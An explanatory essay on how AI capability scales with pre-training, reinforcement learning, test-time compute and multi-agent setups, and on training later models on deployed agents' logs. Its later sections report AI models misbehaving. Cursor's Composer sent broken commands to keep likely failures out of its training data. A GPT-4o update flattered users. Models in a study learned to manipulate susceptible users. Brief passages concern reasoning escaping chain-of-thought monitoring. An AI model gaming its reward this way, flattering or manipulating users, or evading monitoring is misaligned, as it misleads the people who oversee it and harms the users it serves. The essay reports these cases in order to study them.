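The size of this gap depends heavily on the choice of an 80% success threshold. Critics of Naam's article objected that some real tasks may be impossible. In METR's formula with β = 1, if 15% of tasks are impossible for reasons unrelated to their length, the 80% horizon falls to a quarter of its former value. If 19% are impossible, it falls to a twentieth, and above 20% there is no 80% horizon at all. Naam's benchmark figure is also an extrapolation rather than a direct measurement by METR. Still, impossible tasks alone would probably not account for a factor of 133, and METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across kinds of work. The week-long horizon is best read as a measure of self-contained tasks with a checkable result.

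### Many agents on one job

A developer can also scale agents by running more of them. In the usual design, a lead agent breaks the job into parts and writes instructions for each one. Sub-agents work on these parts at the same time, each with its own transcript, and return short reports, which the lead agent combines. This saves time and lets the agents read far more material than one model's input can hold.

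In June 2025, Anthropic described a multi-agent system for web research in which Claude Opus 4 directed several copies of the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 as sub-agents. On the company's internal test, the system scored 90% higher than a single Opus 4 agent. It worked well for questions that could be split into separate searches, such as who sits on the boards of all the information-technology companies in the S&P 500. Early versions started 50 sub-agents for simple questions, and vague instructions led sub-agents to repeat one another's searches.

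Anthropic reported that a single agent typically used about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and a team of agents about 15 times as many. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. The 90% gain therefore doesn't show that dividing the work helped, because the team also used several times as many tokens as a single agent.

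*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), by Yubin Kim and colleagues, separates the two effects better by comparing single agents with four kinds of team at equal budgets, using models from three companies and 180 configurations in all. On financial analysis, where different agents can examine different figures, a team with a lead agent outscored a single agent by about 81%. On a planning task set in Minecraft, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by 39–70%. Each crafting step in that task uses up materials and so changes which steps are possible next. Agents that divide the steps between them must keep explaining the current state to each other, which leaves fewer tokens for planning.

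How a team was organised also affected how errors spread. When agents worked separately with no check on their results, errors grew 17-fold compared with a single agent. With a lead agent reviewing the work, they grew about fourfold. Teams stopped helping, or did harm, once a single agent could solve about 45% of the tasks. If that threshold holds for newer models, better models will benefit less from teamwork on any given task, and teams will be useful mainly for jobs too big or too urgent for one agent.

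Jensen Huang's comparison of sub-agents with hiring leaves out the well-known problem of coordination. Fred Brooks argued in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding programmers to a late project makes it later, since they all have to coordinate. Among n workers there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 120 for 16 agents and 4,950 for 100. A lead agent cuts the number of links to one per sub-agent, but then all communication passes through the lead. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), which tests teams of many sizes on web development, lists redundant output and lack of diversity among the other limits that earlier researchers found.

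Adding agents can't speed up the parts of a job that must happen in order, even if the agents coordinate perfectly. If a share s of the work is sequential, n agents are at most 1/(s + (1 − s)/n) times as fast as one, a formula known as Amdahl's law. With 10% sequential work, 16 agents are at most 6.4 times as fast as one, 100 agents are at most 9.2 times as fast, and the speedup can't exceed ten times with any number of agents.

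Two large projects from early 2026 ran into these limits. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, ran hundreds of agents on a single codebase. At first all agents had equal status and claimed tasks through a shared file. Twenty agents did only as much work as two or three, because they spent most of their time waiting for one another. They also avoided difficult tasks. Cursor got much better results after it divided the agents into planners and workers.

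Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 copies of Claude write a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run. They produced 100,000 lines of code for about $20,000. The agents worked well together while there were many separate failing tests to fix. But when only compiling the Linux kernel remained, all 16 hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes. The agents didn't find a way to divide this work, so Carlini had an existing compiler handle most of the kernel's files, which gave each agent different files, and different bugs, to work on.

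### Agents and people at equal cost

In July 2026 METR proposed the expenditure horizon, a measure that includes cost. It is the budget at which agents and people reach the same score on a problem with a continuous score, such as making a program faster. Agents usually do better than people at smaller budgets and worse at larger ones.

METR measured expenditure horizons on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. From interviews with two frequent contributors, it estimated that a 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500. It then spent more than $10,000 running agents from the March 2026 record, a training time of 85.56 seconds. Their expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,000. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were random variation in the timings and vanished on retesting. GPT-5.5 and Claude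 Opus 4.8 made real improvements, but a $3,000 horizon means only that $3,000 spent on an agent gains as much as $3,000 of human work, which is about 1.2%, or one second of training time.

Running such an agent ten times does not produce ten times the gain. METR explains this by comparing optimisation to picking apples. The agent quickly picks the apples within its reach, leaving none there for a second run, while people are slower but can reach higher. If so, agents would keep their early advantage on a problem that people had already worked on for years, but lose it on one that other agents had already optimised.

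The result is rough because the cost of human work could be far from $2,500, and METR doesn't know whether the developers had trained their models on this contest. METR's set-up was also wasteful, with experiments accounting for 70–90% of the cost of most runs. METR thinks a cheaper set-up would not change the horizons dramatically, because the curves flatten. The test also leaves out people working with agents, who may do better than people or agents alone.

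These curves help answer Toby Ord's question of whether agents are getting more expensive per hour of human work replaced. For any one model, the cost of further progress rises steeply near the model's limit, and Ord found that o3 cost more than a software engineer there. But a stronger successor has a higher limit, and Redwood Research's data showed no rise in relative cost from one frontier model to the next. An employer can avoid the steep part of the curve by stopping the agent when the next dollar would buy more progress from a person. METR suggests measuring an agent's value by the money it has saved up to that point.

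### Is agentic scaling a law of its own?

The time-horizon trend plots progress against calendar date, and models, training and software all changed over that period, so it is not a scaling law. Adding agents improves results on some tasks and worsens them on others. Kim and colleagues fitted a formula that picked the best kind of team for 87% of held-out configurations. The formula is useful for choosing a design, but it doesn't predict how much a tenfold increase in agents would improve results.

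Much of agentic scaling is test-time compute in another form. A longer run is a longer chain of reasoning with commands in it, and agents that work separately on the same question and then vote are doing parallel sampling. Anthropic's finding that token count explains most of the variation in performance supports this. But agents also make observations, such as reading a file or running an experiment, which provide information that reasoning alone can't. These observations require time, money and access that a count of the model's tokens doesn't measure. They are therefore a separate input, but nobody has yet shown that performance follows a predictable curve as observations increase.

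An experiment could settle much of this by taking one model, fixing the total number of tokens, and varying only how often the agent may act and see the result. If the score depended on tokens alone, agentic scaling would just be test-time compute. If the score leveled off with more thinking but kept rising with more observations, and a curve fitted to small numbers of observations predicted the score at ten times as many, that would support a separate scaling law. A similar test for teams would compare one agent with 10 and 100 at equal total cost, on tasks with a known share of sequential work.

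## How the four kinds of scaling depend on and replace one another

Whether or not agents have their own scaling law, they depend on the other three kinds of scaling. In Raschka's description, pre-training gives a model knowledge, post-training makes that knowledge accessible, and the harness lets the model apply it. Developers also substitute one kind of scaling for another, for example by giving a smaller model more test-time compute instead of training a bigger one.

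Base-model quality and RL can both reinforce and partly replace each other, as a toy formula illustrates. Suppose performance equals base-model quality multiplied by the effect of RL, and a developer has 3 × 4 = 12. Doubling base-model quality to 6 also doubles the value of each further unit of RL, so the two reinforce each other. But the developer can also get 12 from 2 × 6 or 6 × 2, so either can partly replace the other. Replacement fails when one factor is close to zero, because no amount of RL can make up for a base model that never succeeds.

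### A better base model gains more from RL

Kanishk Gandhi and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, ran the same RL on two small base models, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, using Countdown, a game of combining a few numbers to reach a target. Qwen improved far more than Llama. Even before RL, Qwen sometimes checked its work and backed out of dead ends, which Llama rarely did. When the team fine-tuned Llama on examples of these habits before RL, it improved about as much as Qwen, even if the examples ended in wrong answers. Further pre-training on text rich in these habits also closed the gap.

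Shen and colleagues measured the dependence on pre-training more precisely in their chess experiments, using 36 combinations of pre-training and RL. They summarise the results in a joint scaling law:

score = f(L) + g × log₁₀(C / C₀)

- L is the pre-training loss
- C is the RL compute, and C₀ a fixed reference amount
- f(L) is the score after the reference amount of RL
- g is the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute

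g rose with the number of pre-training tokens (a correlation of 0.84) and, more weakly, with model size. This suggests that better pre-training provides a head start and also increases the gains from RL. As an invented example, suppose one base model gains 4 points from each tenfold increase in RL and another, trained on more text, gains 6. A hundredfold increase then adds 8 points to the first and 12 to the second.

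Loss also predicted the score better after more RL. The rank correlation between loss and score rose from 0.93 at the smallest reference amount of RL to 0.99 at the largest, while scores before any RL followed loss less closely. Testing a model with little RL can therefore understate the benefit of its pre-training. This may have happened with GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released without reasoning training.

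The pattern also held in maths, for 14 checkpoints of one language model taken after 10 billion to 200 billion tokens of pre-training. However, the law applies only to the rising part of the RL curve. On easy puzzles, strong models neared the maximum score, and their measured gains shrank.

The experiments also show when to stop pre-training and start RL. With a small total compute budget, starting RL early did not make up for the weaker base model. As the budget grew, the best share for RL rose from 5% to 32% in the smallest model tested this way. These shares are best when the model gets only one attempt. To maximize the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, more pre-training was often the better use of compute in the larger models. A developer whose customers can reliably check answers, and so can use many attempts, may have reason to use less compute for RL.

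### From RL to long reasoning and long runs

The audio models in the section on test-time compute are a direct test of whether RL makes long reasoning worthwhile. Longer reasoning clearly helped them only after they were trained with RL that rewarded good reasoning.

Akshit Sinha and colleagues tested the link from reasoning to long runs in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025). To measure only how long a model can carry out a plan, they gave it both the plan and the knowledge it needed. The model received a dictionary that paired words with numbers, and at each turn it had to look up a few words and add their numbers to a running total. Larger models kept the total correct for many more turns, even when the smaller ones were almost perfect on a single turn.

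Models also became more likely to make mistakes when their earlier mistakes were in the transcript, which is worse than the independent errors the pⁿ formula assumes. Making the model larger did not solve this, but letting it reason before each answer largely did. For long runs, then, a bigger base model could not fully replace reasoning. The task is artificial, though, and a real agent often has a failed test or an error message to help it recover.

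### How much training a longer answer replaces

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) is the classic measurement of how training compute and test-time compute can replace each other. Jones trained networks to play the board game Hex and let them search through possible moves before choosing one. Ten times as much training compute reduced the test-time compute needed for a given playing strength by a factor of about 15. In a 2023 study for Epoch AI, Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson examined several techniques, including search and repeated sampling. They found that developers could typically reduce training compute by a factor of about ten if they used 10 to 100 times as much compute on each answer. The reduction could be larger when checking an answer took little compute.

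Even at these favorable rates, replacing training compute with test-time compute can increase the total, because the developer saves on training once but uses more compute for every answer. The invented model takes 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to pre-train and 10¹⁴ for a direct answer. At Jones's rate, training it with a tenth of the compute would save 1.08 × 10²⁵ FLOP and add 1.4 × 10¹⁵ to each answer. The added compute would cancel the saving after 7.7 billion answers, which 100 million people asking ten questions a day would reach in about eight days. Hex may be a poor guide to language models, but even a much better rate would only delay that point. For a mathematical conjecture that needs only one proof, the same exchange would save far more compute than it added.

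Snell and colleagues included the volume of use in their comparison. They asked whether a small model with extra test-time compute could beat a model about 14 times larger when both had the same total budget for pre-training and use. If the larger model has M times as many parameters and both train on D tokens, the small model can use this many times as much compute per answer:

M + 3 × (D/T) × (M − 1)

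Here T is the number of tokens that the larger model would generate over its lifetime. With M = 14, the small model can generate 258 times as many tokens per question under light use (T = 0.16 × D), but only 16 times as many under heavy use (T = 22 × D). The small model with this extra test-time compute did well on easy and medium questions, especially under light use. On the hardest questions, where the small model almost never succeeded, the larger model was the better use of compute.

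Pre-training can also replace written reasoning. An OpenAI study by Wang and colleagues, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026), found that a model's ability to reason without writing out the steps closely tracks improvements in pre-training. A better base model can do some of the reasoning within its forward passes, the computations that produce each token, where an older model had to write it out. It may then need fewer tokens for the same problem, but the change also leaves less written reasoning for people or software to monitor.

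### Why heavy use favours smaller models

The total compute used to run a model overtakes the compute used to pre-train it when the model has generated three tokens for every training token, the threshold from the first section. For the invented model, that is 60 trillion tokens, or 120 billion direct answers of 500 tokens each. If each answer instead uses 50,000 tokens of reasoning, the model reaches the threshold after 1.2 billion answers, a hundredth as many.

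Since use can cost as much as training, a developer should choose the model size that minimises the sum of both. Hoffmann's equation with the corrected constants makes the comparison possible. These three dense models would all have a loss of about 1.92:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Pre-training compute | Compute per generated token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 262 billion | 4.5 trillion | 0.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 5.2 × 10¹¹ FLOP |
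| 100 billion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 2.0 × 10¹¹ FLOP |
| 70 billion | 61 trillion | 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 1.4 × 10¹¹ FLOP |

The largest model takes the least compute to train. The 100-billion-parameter model takes 1.7 times as much, but it uses so much less compute per generated token that its total is lower once it has generated 15 trillion tokens. At 60 trillion, its total is 38% lower. Going down to 70 billion parameters requires three times as much training text again and reduces total compute only after about 230 trillion generated tokens. A model with fewer than about 38 billion parameters could not reach the target error with any amount of text, because the error from its small size alone would exceed the target.

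Nikhil Sardana and colleagues built this kind of calculation into a scaling law in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024). They concluded that a developer expecting around a billion requests should use a smaller model and train it for longer than under Hoffmann's ratio. They also trained 47 models and found that quality kept improving up to 10,000 tokens per parameter, 500 times that ratio. According to Shen and colleagues, Roberts and colleagues (2026) later extended scaling laws to repeated sampling.

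RL strengthens the case for small models even before deployment, because each rollout takes less compute on a smaller model. The joint law also supports smaller models, since the gain from each tenfold increase in RL depended more on pre-training tokens than on model size. Shen and colleagues nevertheless found that the best number of pre-training tokens stayed close to Hoffmann's recommendation. Their calculation covers only training compute, so it leaves out the compute used to serve customers, which is the main reason to depart from Hoffmann's ratio.

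### How laboratories divide their compute

Few developers publish how they divide training compute between pre-training and RL. The known figures suggest that RL's share has grown quickly since DeepSeek's R1-Zero. Khatri and colleagues put RL for that model at 3.75% of pre-training compute. In December 2025, DeepSeek reported a post-training budget of more than 10% of the pre-training cost for V3.2. For Grok 4, xAI used roughly as much compute on RL as on pre-training, which would put RL at about half of the total.

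Shen and colleagues extrapolate an optimal RL share of 20–28% for chess, which falls between these cases. This result can't show which company chose well, because it covers budgets only up to 10²¹ FLOP, about ten thousand times less than the invented model's pre-training. RL's share can also be larger when measured in chip time than in FLOP, because RL spends much of its time generating text, which often leaves a chip's arithmetic units idle.

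Final training runs use only part of an AI company's compute. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, roughly $5 billion of it on research and development and $2 billion on serving users. The final runs of the models released that year accounted for a minority of the $5 billion, and most of the rest went to experiments and unreleased models. A developer choosing between pre-training and RL is therefore also choosing which experiments to run, and those experiments can improve the next model as well as the current one.

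### What improves when loss stands still

Comparing models with the same pre-training loss separates the base model's contribution from everything added later. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives figures from Kaplan's article, which combines OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's internal capability index:

| Model | Reasoning training | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
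|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | Yes | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | Yes | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | No | about 0.876 | 137 |

o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same loss. GPT-4.5, a better base model without reasoning training, scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o. The effect of post-training is smaller in Anthropic's models. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly identical losses but score 130, 133 and 140. Their similar losses also support Ord's assumption that Sonnet 3.6 and 3.7 share a base model.

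If the two gains added up, a model with GPT-4.5's loss and o3's post-training would score 159. The nearest real model is GPT-5.5, which has about the same loss as GPT-4.5 and scores 159 on Epoch AI's public index. The exact match is partly luck, because the two indices may differ slightly and GPT-5.5 had another year of RL improvements. Still, this comparison gives no sign that the combined gain exceeds the sum of the two on this scale. Because the scale is logistic, a fixed number of extra points multiplies a model's odds of success on a task by a fixed factor, so when gains add up in points, their effects on the odds multiply.

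The 22-point difference reflects both RL and o3's greater use of test-time compute. It also includes the effect of introducing reasoning training, which a company can do only once.

A better guide to continuing progress comes from Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, a LessWrong post of 30 November 2026. It covers 19 reasoning models with published weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to a trillion parameters. Ivanov measured each base model's loss on recent text, adjusted for differences between tokenizers, and fitted a linear formula:

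ECI = a + b × loss + c × release date

The formula explains 90% of the variation in scores. Among models with equal loss, better post-training, longer reasoning and everything else raised the score by 6.9 points a year, which is the value of c (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models gained 13.3 points a year over the same era, so progress at fixed loss was 52% as fast (35–75%). The result was nearly the same whether Ivanov measured loss on code, web text or other material, so there is less reason to worry that OpenAI's loss series is misleading because it uses only code.

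The regression can't separate the different changes that the release date stands for. During those 18 months, developers ran more RL and let models reason for longer, but many also trained on the output of stronger closed models. Some of the 6.9 points may therefore come from other companies' pre-training. Errors in measuring loss would also inflate c. They make the estimated effect of loss too small, and because loss tends to fall over time, the regression attributes part of that effect to the release date. The formula also assumes that a year adds the same number of points to a weak base model as to a strong one, so it can't test whether pre-training and RL reinforce each other.

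When each company sped up also suggests a large role for RL. A comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong page, separates the ECI trend by company. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. nostalgebraist suggests that each company had the same single speed-up when it began large-scale RL for reasoning. But Anthropic released a reasoning model, Sonnet 3.7, in February 2025, so this explanation works only if the company took most of another year to scale up that training.

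### Capping pre-training loss

Pachocki argues that the varied methods used in AI are "mostly *harnessing* the intelligence" that comes from pre-training. Companies could therefore slow AI development by agreeing on common limits for pre-training, based on loss and other measurements. Each would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone.

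Loss has an advantage over training compute as the basis for such a limit, because it falls whether a developer uses more chips or better methods. Mowshowitz quotes a METR staff member who prefers it for this reason, but objects that loss misses "at least half the picture". For example, on the figures in the table above, a limit between 0.876 and 0.90 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Kaplan accepts that loss is an excellent research tool and useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pre-training, but he thinks a low loss implies only a minimum level of capability, not a maximum.

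凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's article, describes the further objection that a company could easily make its loss look worse without weakening the model. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but its loss on ordinary text would be infinite because it gives some actual tokens a probability of zero. Less conspicuously, a company could multiply every probability the model gives to a real token by 0.95 and spread the rest over nonsense. That would raise the loss by 0.051, equivalent to more than two years of progress at the rate Cotra and Denain measured for OpenAI before 2026, and the company could reverse it at any time. Auditors would therefore need access to the model and its software, and Kaplan does propose placing outside auditors inside the companies.

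Kaplan also objects that a cap would push effort into RL, which he considers riskier. Companies that can't improve the base model will do more post-training, perhaps on smaller base models. A flawed grader can reward behaviour its designers didn't want, and more RL gives such flaws more influence. Anthropic uses thousands of RL environments and, 凤凰网 reports, has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would track loss alongside the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

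Ivanov's regression implies that if a cap froze loss and everything else continued as before, progress would continue at about half its current speed, so a gain of 20 ECI points would take 2.9 years instead of 1.5. Ivanov concludes that a cap would "at most halve" the speed of progress, assuming the result carries over to closed models, which is far from certain. He adds that this slowdown might still be worthwhile, or even the right amount.

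"At most" is correct only if progress at fixed loss would continue at least as fast as now. Kaplan's prediction supports this for the first year or two, since companies would move people and chips from pre-training to RL. Over a longer period, the joint law of Shen and colleagues suggests that progress would slow. With the base model frozen, each equal gain from RL would require another tenfold increase in compute, and in their smallest chess model the ceiling on RL depended on pre-training loss. A cap could therefore have little effect at first and slow progress more later. Companies would also use the delay to find better training methods, as Lorica notes, so they might reach the next limit soon after the cap rose.

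## How the work of deployed agents becomes training data

Agents leave records of their work, and developers can train later models on those records. Jensen Huang described this loop on the Lex Fridman Podcast, saying that people select the experience worth memorising before it goes back into pre-training. He also expects most training data to be synthetic, and therefore expects compute to limit training more than data does. If he is right, the records from every released agent help train its successor, and a company with more customers gets better training data.

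### From a logged run to a training example

Suppose the agent in the earlier example, which repairs a program that crashes on accented names, is working for a customer. The log contains the customer's request, the files the agent opened, the commands it ran and their results. It doesn't contain the rest of the customer's system, so the developer usually can't restart the job and let the model try again. It also lacks anything the customer wanted but didn't type.

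The developer then needs to know whether the agent's work succeeded. An RL environment has an automatic grader, but customers rarely grade anything, so the developer has to infer success from what customers do with the work. That inference can be wrong, because a customer may keep a bad repair whose fault only appears months later, or discard a good one because plans have changed.

Filtering the runs can teach the model to exploit the filter. Cursor, the coding-tool company, at first discarded runs in which its agent, Composer, sent an invalid command to a tool. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Composer learned to send broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which kept those failures out of its training data. Cursor fixed this by counting such runs as failures.

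Runs that pass the filter can be used for training in several ways. Fine-tuning on successful runs teaches the model to imitate them but gives it no examples of what to avoid, whereas RL also uses failed runs. Pre-training can use the whole log, including what the tools returned, but it trains the model to predict bad commands as well as good ones unless someone has removed the bad ones, and only the next base model benefits.

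RL also works best on runs from the model being trained, but logs come from an older version. The standard correction multiplies a run's influence by the new model's probability of producing it, divided by the old model's. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes production systems that record the probability of each action for this purpose. The correction becomes unstable in long runs. If the new model gives each of 1,000 tokens a probability 1% higher than the old model did, the ratio for the whole run is 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000, and a few such runs can dominate an update. Developers can cap the ratio or collect fresh runs very often.

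### Training on live traffic

Cursor chose to collect fresh runs. Its Tab model guesses a programmer's next edit and displays it as a suggestion. In September 2025, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explained the training with a simplified reward of +0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the programmer accepts with probability p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is:

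0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Cursor's model maximises its reward by showing only suggestions that users are at least 25% likely to accept. Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release each version and collect the data for the next update.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. Programmers therefore accepted almost exactly as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) but saw fewer unwanted ones. If the old acceptance rate was 30%, for example, rejected suggestions fell by about 30%. That makes the tool less distracting, but it isn't evidence that the model writes better code.

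By March 2026, Cursor was using a similar method on Composer, which carries out whole programming tasks. In each cycle, which takes about five hours, the company collects billions of tokens of user interactions, turns users' reactions into rewards, updates all the weights and tests the new version for regressions. In a comparison on live users, the agent's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13% and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. These figures seem to describe the training as a whole rather than a single cycle. The reward is noisy, and each update needs a large batch to make any progress.

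Live traffic also provides less information than its volume suggests. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day. Even if each one ended in a clear acceptance or rejection, a year of requests would yield at most 1.5 × 10¹¹ bits. At Ord's estimate of 3 bits per token, the invented model's 20 trillion training tokens yield 6 × 10¹³ bits, about 400 times as many. Tab's data is unusually relevant to Cursor's product, but it can't replace pre-training.

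Cursor's approach was unusual. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain wrote that most other developers trained on fixed datasets or paid people to label examples. GitHub, which makes a competing product, trains dozens of candidate models a month for its edit suggestions and tries the best on a small share of live requests, but it uses those trials to choose between models, not to train them. The economics survey found few well-documented cases of RL in production, because many papers labelled "real-world" report only simulations or tests on historical data.

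Programming suits this method because users react quickly. Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues expect agents that work on longer tasks to get less frequent but higher-quality feedback, because the user will judge a finished result.

### Customers' runs, laboratory runs and synthetic environments

A developer can get agent runs from its customers, from its own use of its models or from environments built for training. Grok 4.5 is the best-documented case of a frontier model trained on customer data at scale. Cursor and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company (formerly xAI), trained it together and released it on 8 July 2026, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* reports that the training included trillions of tokens of Cursor data, much of it showing how developers and agents interact with code. Two trillion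 tokens, the lowest figure consistent with "trillions", would equal a tenth of the invented model's training text.

The same model also learned from synthetic environments that other agents had built. Engineers specified a problem and a way to verify solutions, and large groups of agents then built, tested and refined the environment. Cursor estimates that some of these environments would have taken hundreds of engineers months to build. Cursor had already used 25 times as many synthetic tasks for Composer 2.5 as for Composer 2, because the model was getting most of its training problems right. *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes one method of making these tasks. An agent removes a feature from a real codebase that has many tests, the model being trained must put the feature back, and the tests for that feature then grade the result.

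SpaceXAI used Grok 4.5 in the laboratory to produce new example runs in science, software and office work for fine-tuning Grok 4.6, which was released five weeks after Grok 4.5. It used models to filter out bad runs. Grok 4.6 scored 61 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, up from 56. But *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026) also lists a longer supplementary training run, better methods and a wide range of RL tasks, so how much the example runs contributed is unknown.

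Developers also use interactive environments to train agents that operate a computer through its screen. The *UI-Venus-1.5 Technical Report* (2026) argues that agents trained only on fixed recordings fail when they meet unfamiliar screen layouts, so its agent also practises on live software. The *Mano Technical Report* (2025) describes a pool of browsers and virtual computers in which the model generates runs. Updating the model during these interactions would take too long, so the team collects the runs first and filters them before training, partly to limit the number of failures.

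On this evidence, synthetic environments probably produce most of the gains in ability. A developer can set their difficulty, reset them and check the result, but can rarely do any of that with a customer's run. The advantage of live data is that it includes real users, who are much harder to simulate than computers. The benefits measured at Cursor fit this division. Live RL made its products faster and less annoying, but Cursor turned to harder synthetic tasks when it wanted a more intelligent model. Grok 4.5 could be an exception, given how much customer data was used to train it. To settle the question, a developer would have to train the same model with and without customer data and publish both results.

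If synthetic environments do matter most, Huang is right that agents help train their successors, but having the most customers is less of an advantage than the loop implies. A laboratory with few customers can still have agents build environments if it has enough compute and a reliable way to check the answers.

### What remains of a million runs

Customers' runs could supply such environments. In a hypothetical case, a developer has a million logs of these runs, each 50,000 tokens long, and permission to train on them.

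| Requirement | Share kept | Runs left |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to train on the run | – | 1,000,000 |
| A reliable check of the outcome | 20% | 200,000 |
| Enough information to rebuild the starting state | 25% | 50,000 |
| A task the model sometimes solves and sometimes fails | 30% | 15,000 |

Only 1.5% of the runs become useful RL tasks. The last share is close to the one-third of tasks on which METR found mixed results for GPT-5, but METR's tasks were near the limit of the model's ability. Everyday requests are mostly easier, so the real share may be lower.

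One log isn't enough to tell whether a task belongs in the last row, so the model has to attempt each of the 50,000 rebuilt tasks again. Sixteen attempts at each would take 40 billion tokens, or 8 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than a thousandth of the compute used to pre-train the invented model. Compute is a minor obstacle compared with checking outcomes and rebuilding customers' systems. The remaining 15,000 tasks would be worth $15 million at $1,000 each, the cost assumed earlier for a hand-built task.

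The other 985,000 runs can still go into pre-training, but they would add little text. The logs from all one million runs total 50 billion tokens, or 0.25% of the hypothetical model's training text. Collecting one trillion tokens would take 20 million such runs.

### Model collapse

Training on model output can also degrade a model, as Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, had it write a new dataset, trained the next model on that and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, the model responded to a prompt about church architecture with a list of jackrabbits in various colours.

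Rare material disappears first when models train on the output of earlier models. Suppose one document in 1,000 mentions a certain disease, and each model trains on 1,000 documents written by the previous one. Even a model that reproduces the frequencies perfectly has a 37% chance of writing no document about the disease, since 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.37. If that happens, neither the next model nor any later one can learn about the disease from its training data.

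This experiment replaced the data in every generation, which developers have no reason to do. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that they can keep the human text and add the synthetic text to it. In a simple statistical model, linear regression, the error after n generations depends on the choice as follows:

- replacing the data: error = e × n
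- accumulating the data: error = e × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

Here e is the error of a model trained on the original data alone. With accumulation, the nth dataset makes up only 1/n of the total, so its noise adds only 1/n² to the error. The sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, no matter how many generations follow. Small language models and image models also avoided collapse when the team accumulated data. Shumailov's team had found that keeping 10% of the original data made the decline much milder.

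Synthetic data can still make a model worse, even when the damage is bounded. In *Strong Model Collapse* (2024), Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues showed, again in a simplified setting, that even a small fixed share of lower-quality synthetic data can eventually stop larger datasets from helping. But in *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024), Yunzhen Feng and colleagues found that even an imperfect checker can make synthetic data useful by selecting the better outputs.

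Training on agent logs is less likely to cause collapse than training on the text in these experiments, because the logs include results from compilers, databases and other software. Those results come from outside the model, so a failed test can reveal the model's mistakes. An agent's summary of its own work lacks this outside check. A developer that trains on millions of summaries without comparing them with the logs could approach the conditions in which collapse occurs.

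### Training on approval

Training on human feedback can also make a model worse. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, praised bad ideas and encouraged angry or impulsive decisions. It began to withdraw the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

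A rating records how a user feels when they read an answer, often before the consequences are clear. If 80% of users approve of an answer that praises a bad business plan and 60% approve of honest criticism, RL on these ratings will make the praise more likely. OpenAI's trial with live users couldn't catch this problem, because those users liked the new version. Some expert testers had felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and trusted the positive results.

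Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue that models find it harder to get away with cheating real users than a simulated grader, because users want to get something done. They say this holds only if the reward captures what users want, which GPT-4o's reward did not. Code that stays in a project for weeks is stronger evidence that users got what they wanted than a thumbs-up, though it can still contain unnoticed faults. Cursor's Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because code it hadn't written could not lower its reward. Cursor noticed the change in editing rates and corrected the reward.

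An average can also hide harm to a minority of users. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), by Marcus Williams and colleagues, found in experiments with simulated users that models could learn to manipulate the few who were susceptible while behaving normally with everyone else.

### Permission to use customers' work

Contracts and privacy law exclude many agent runs from training before any filtering begins. Anthropic's *Updates to our consumer terms* (2025) required existing users to choose by 8 October 2025 whether to allow training on their new and resumed chats and coding sessions. Anthropic keeps the data for up to five years if they agree and normally 30 days if they don't. In either case, it doesn't train on "incognito" chats, according to its *Is my data used for model training*. But a user who clicks thumbs up or down submits the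 whole conversation, which Anthropic may train on after separating it from the user's identity.

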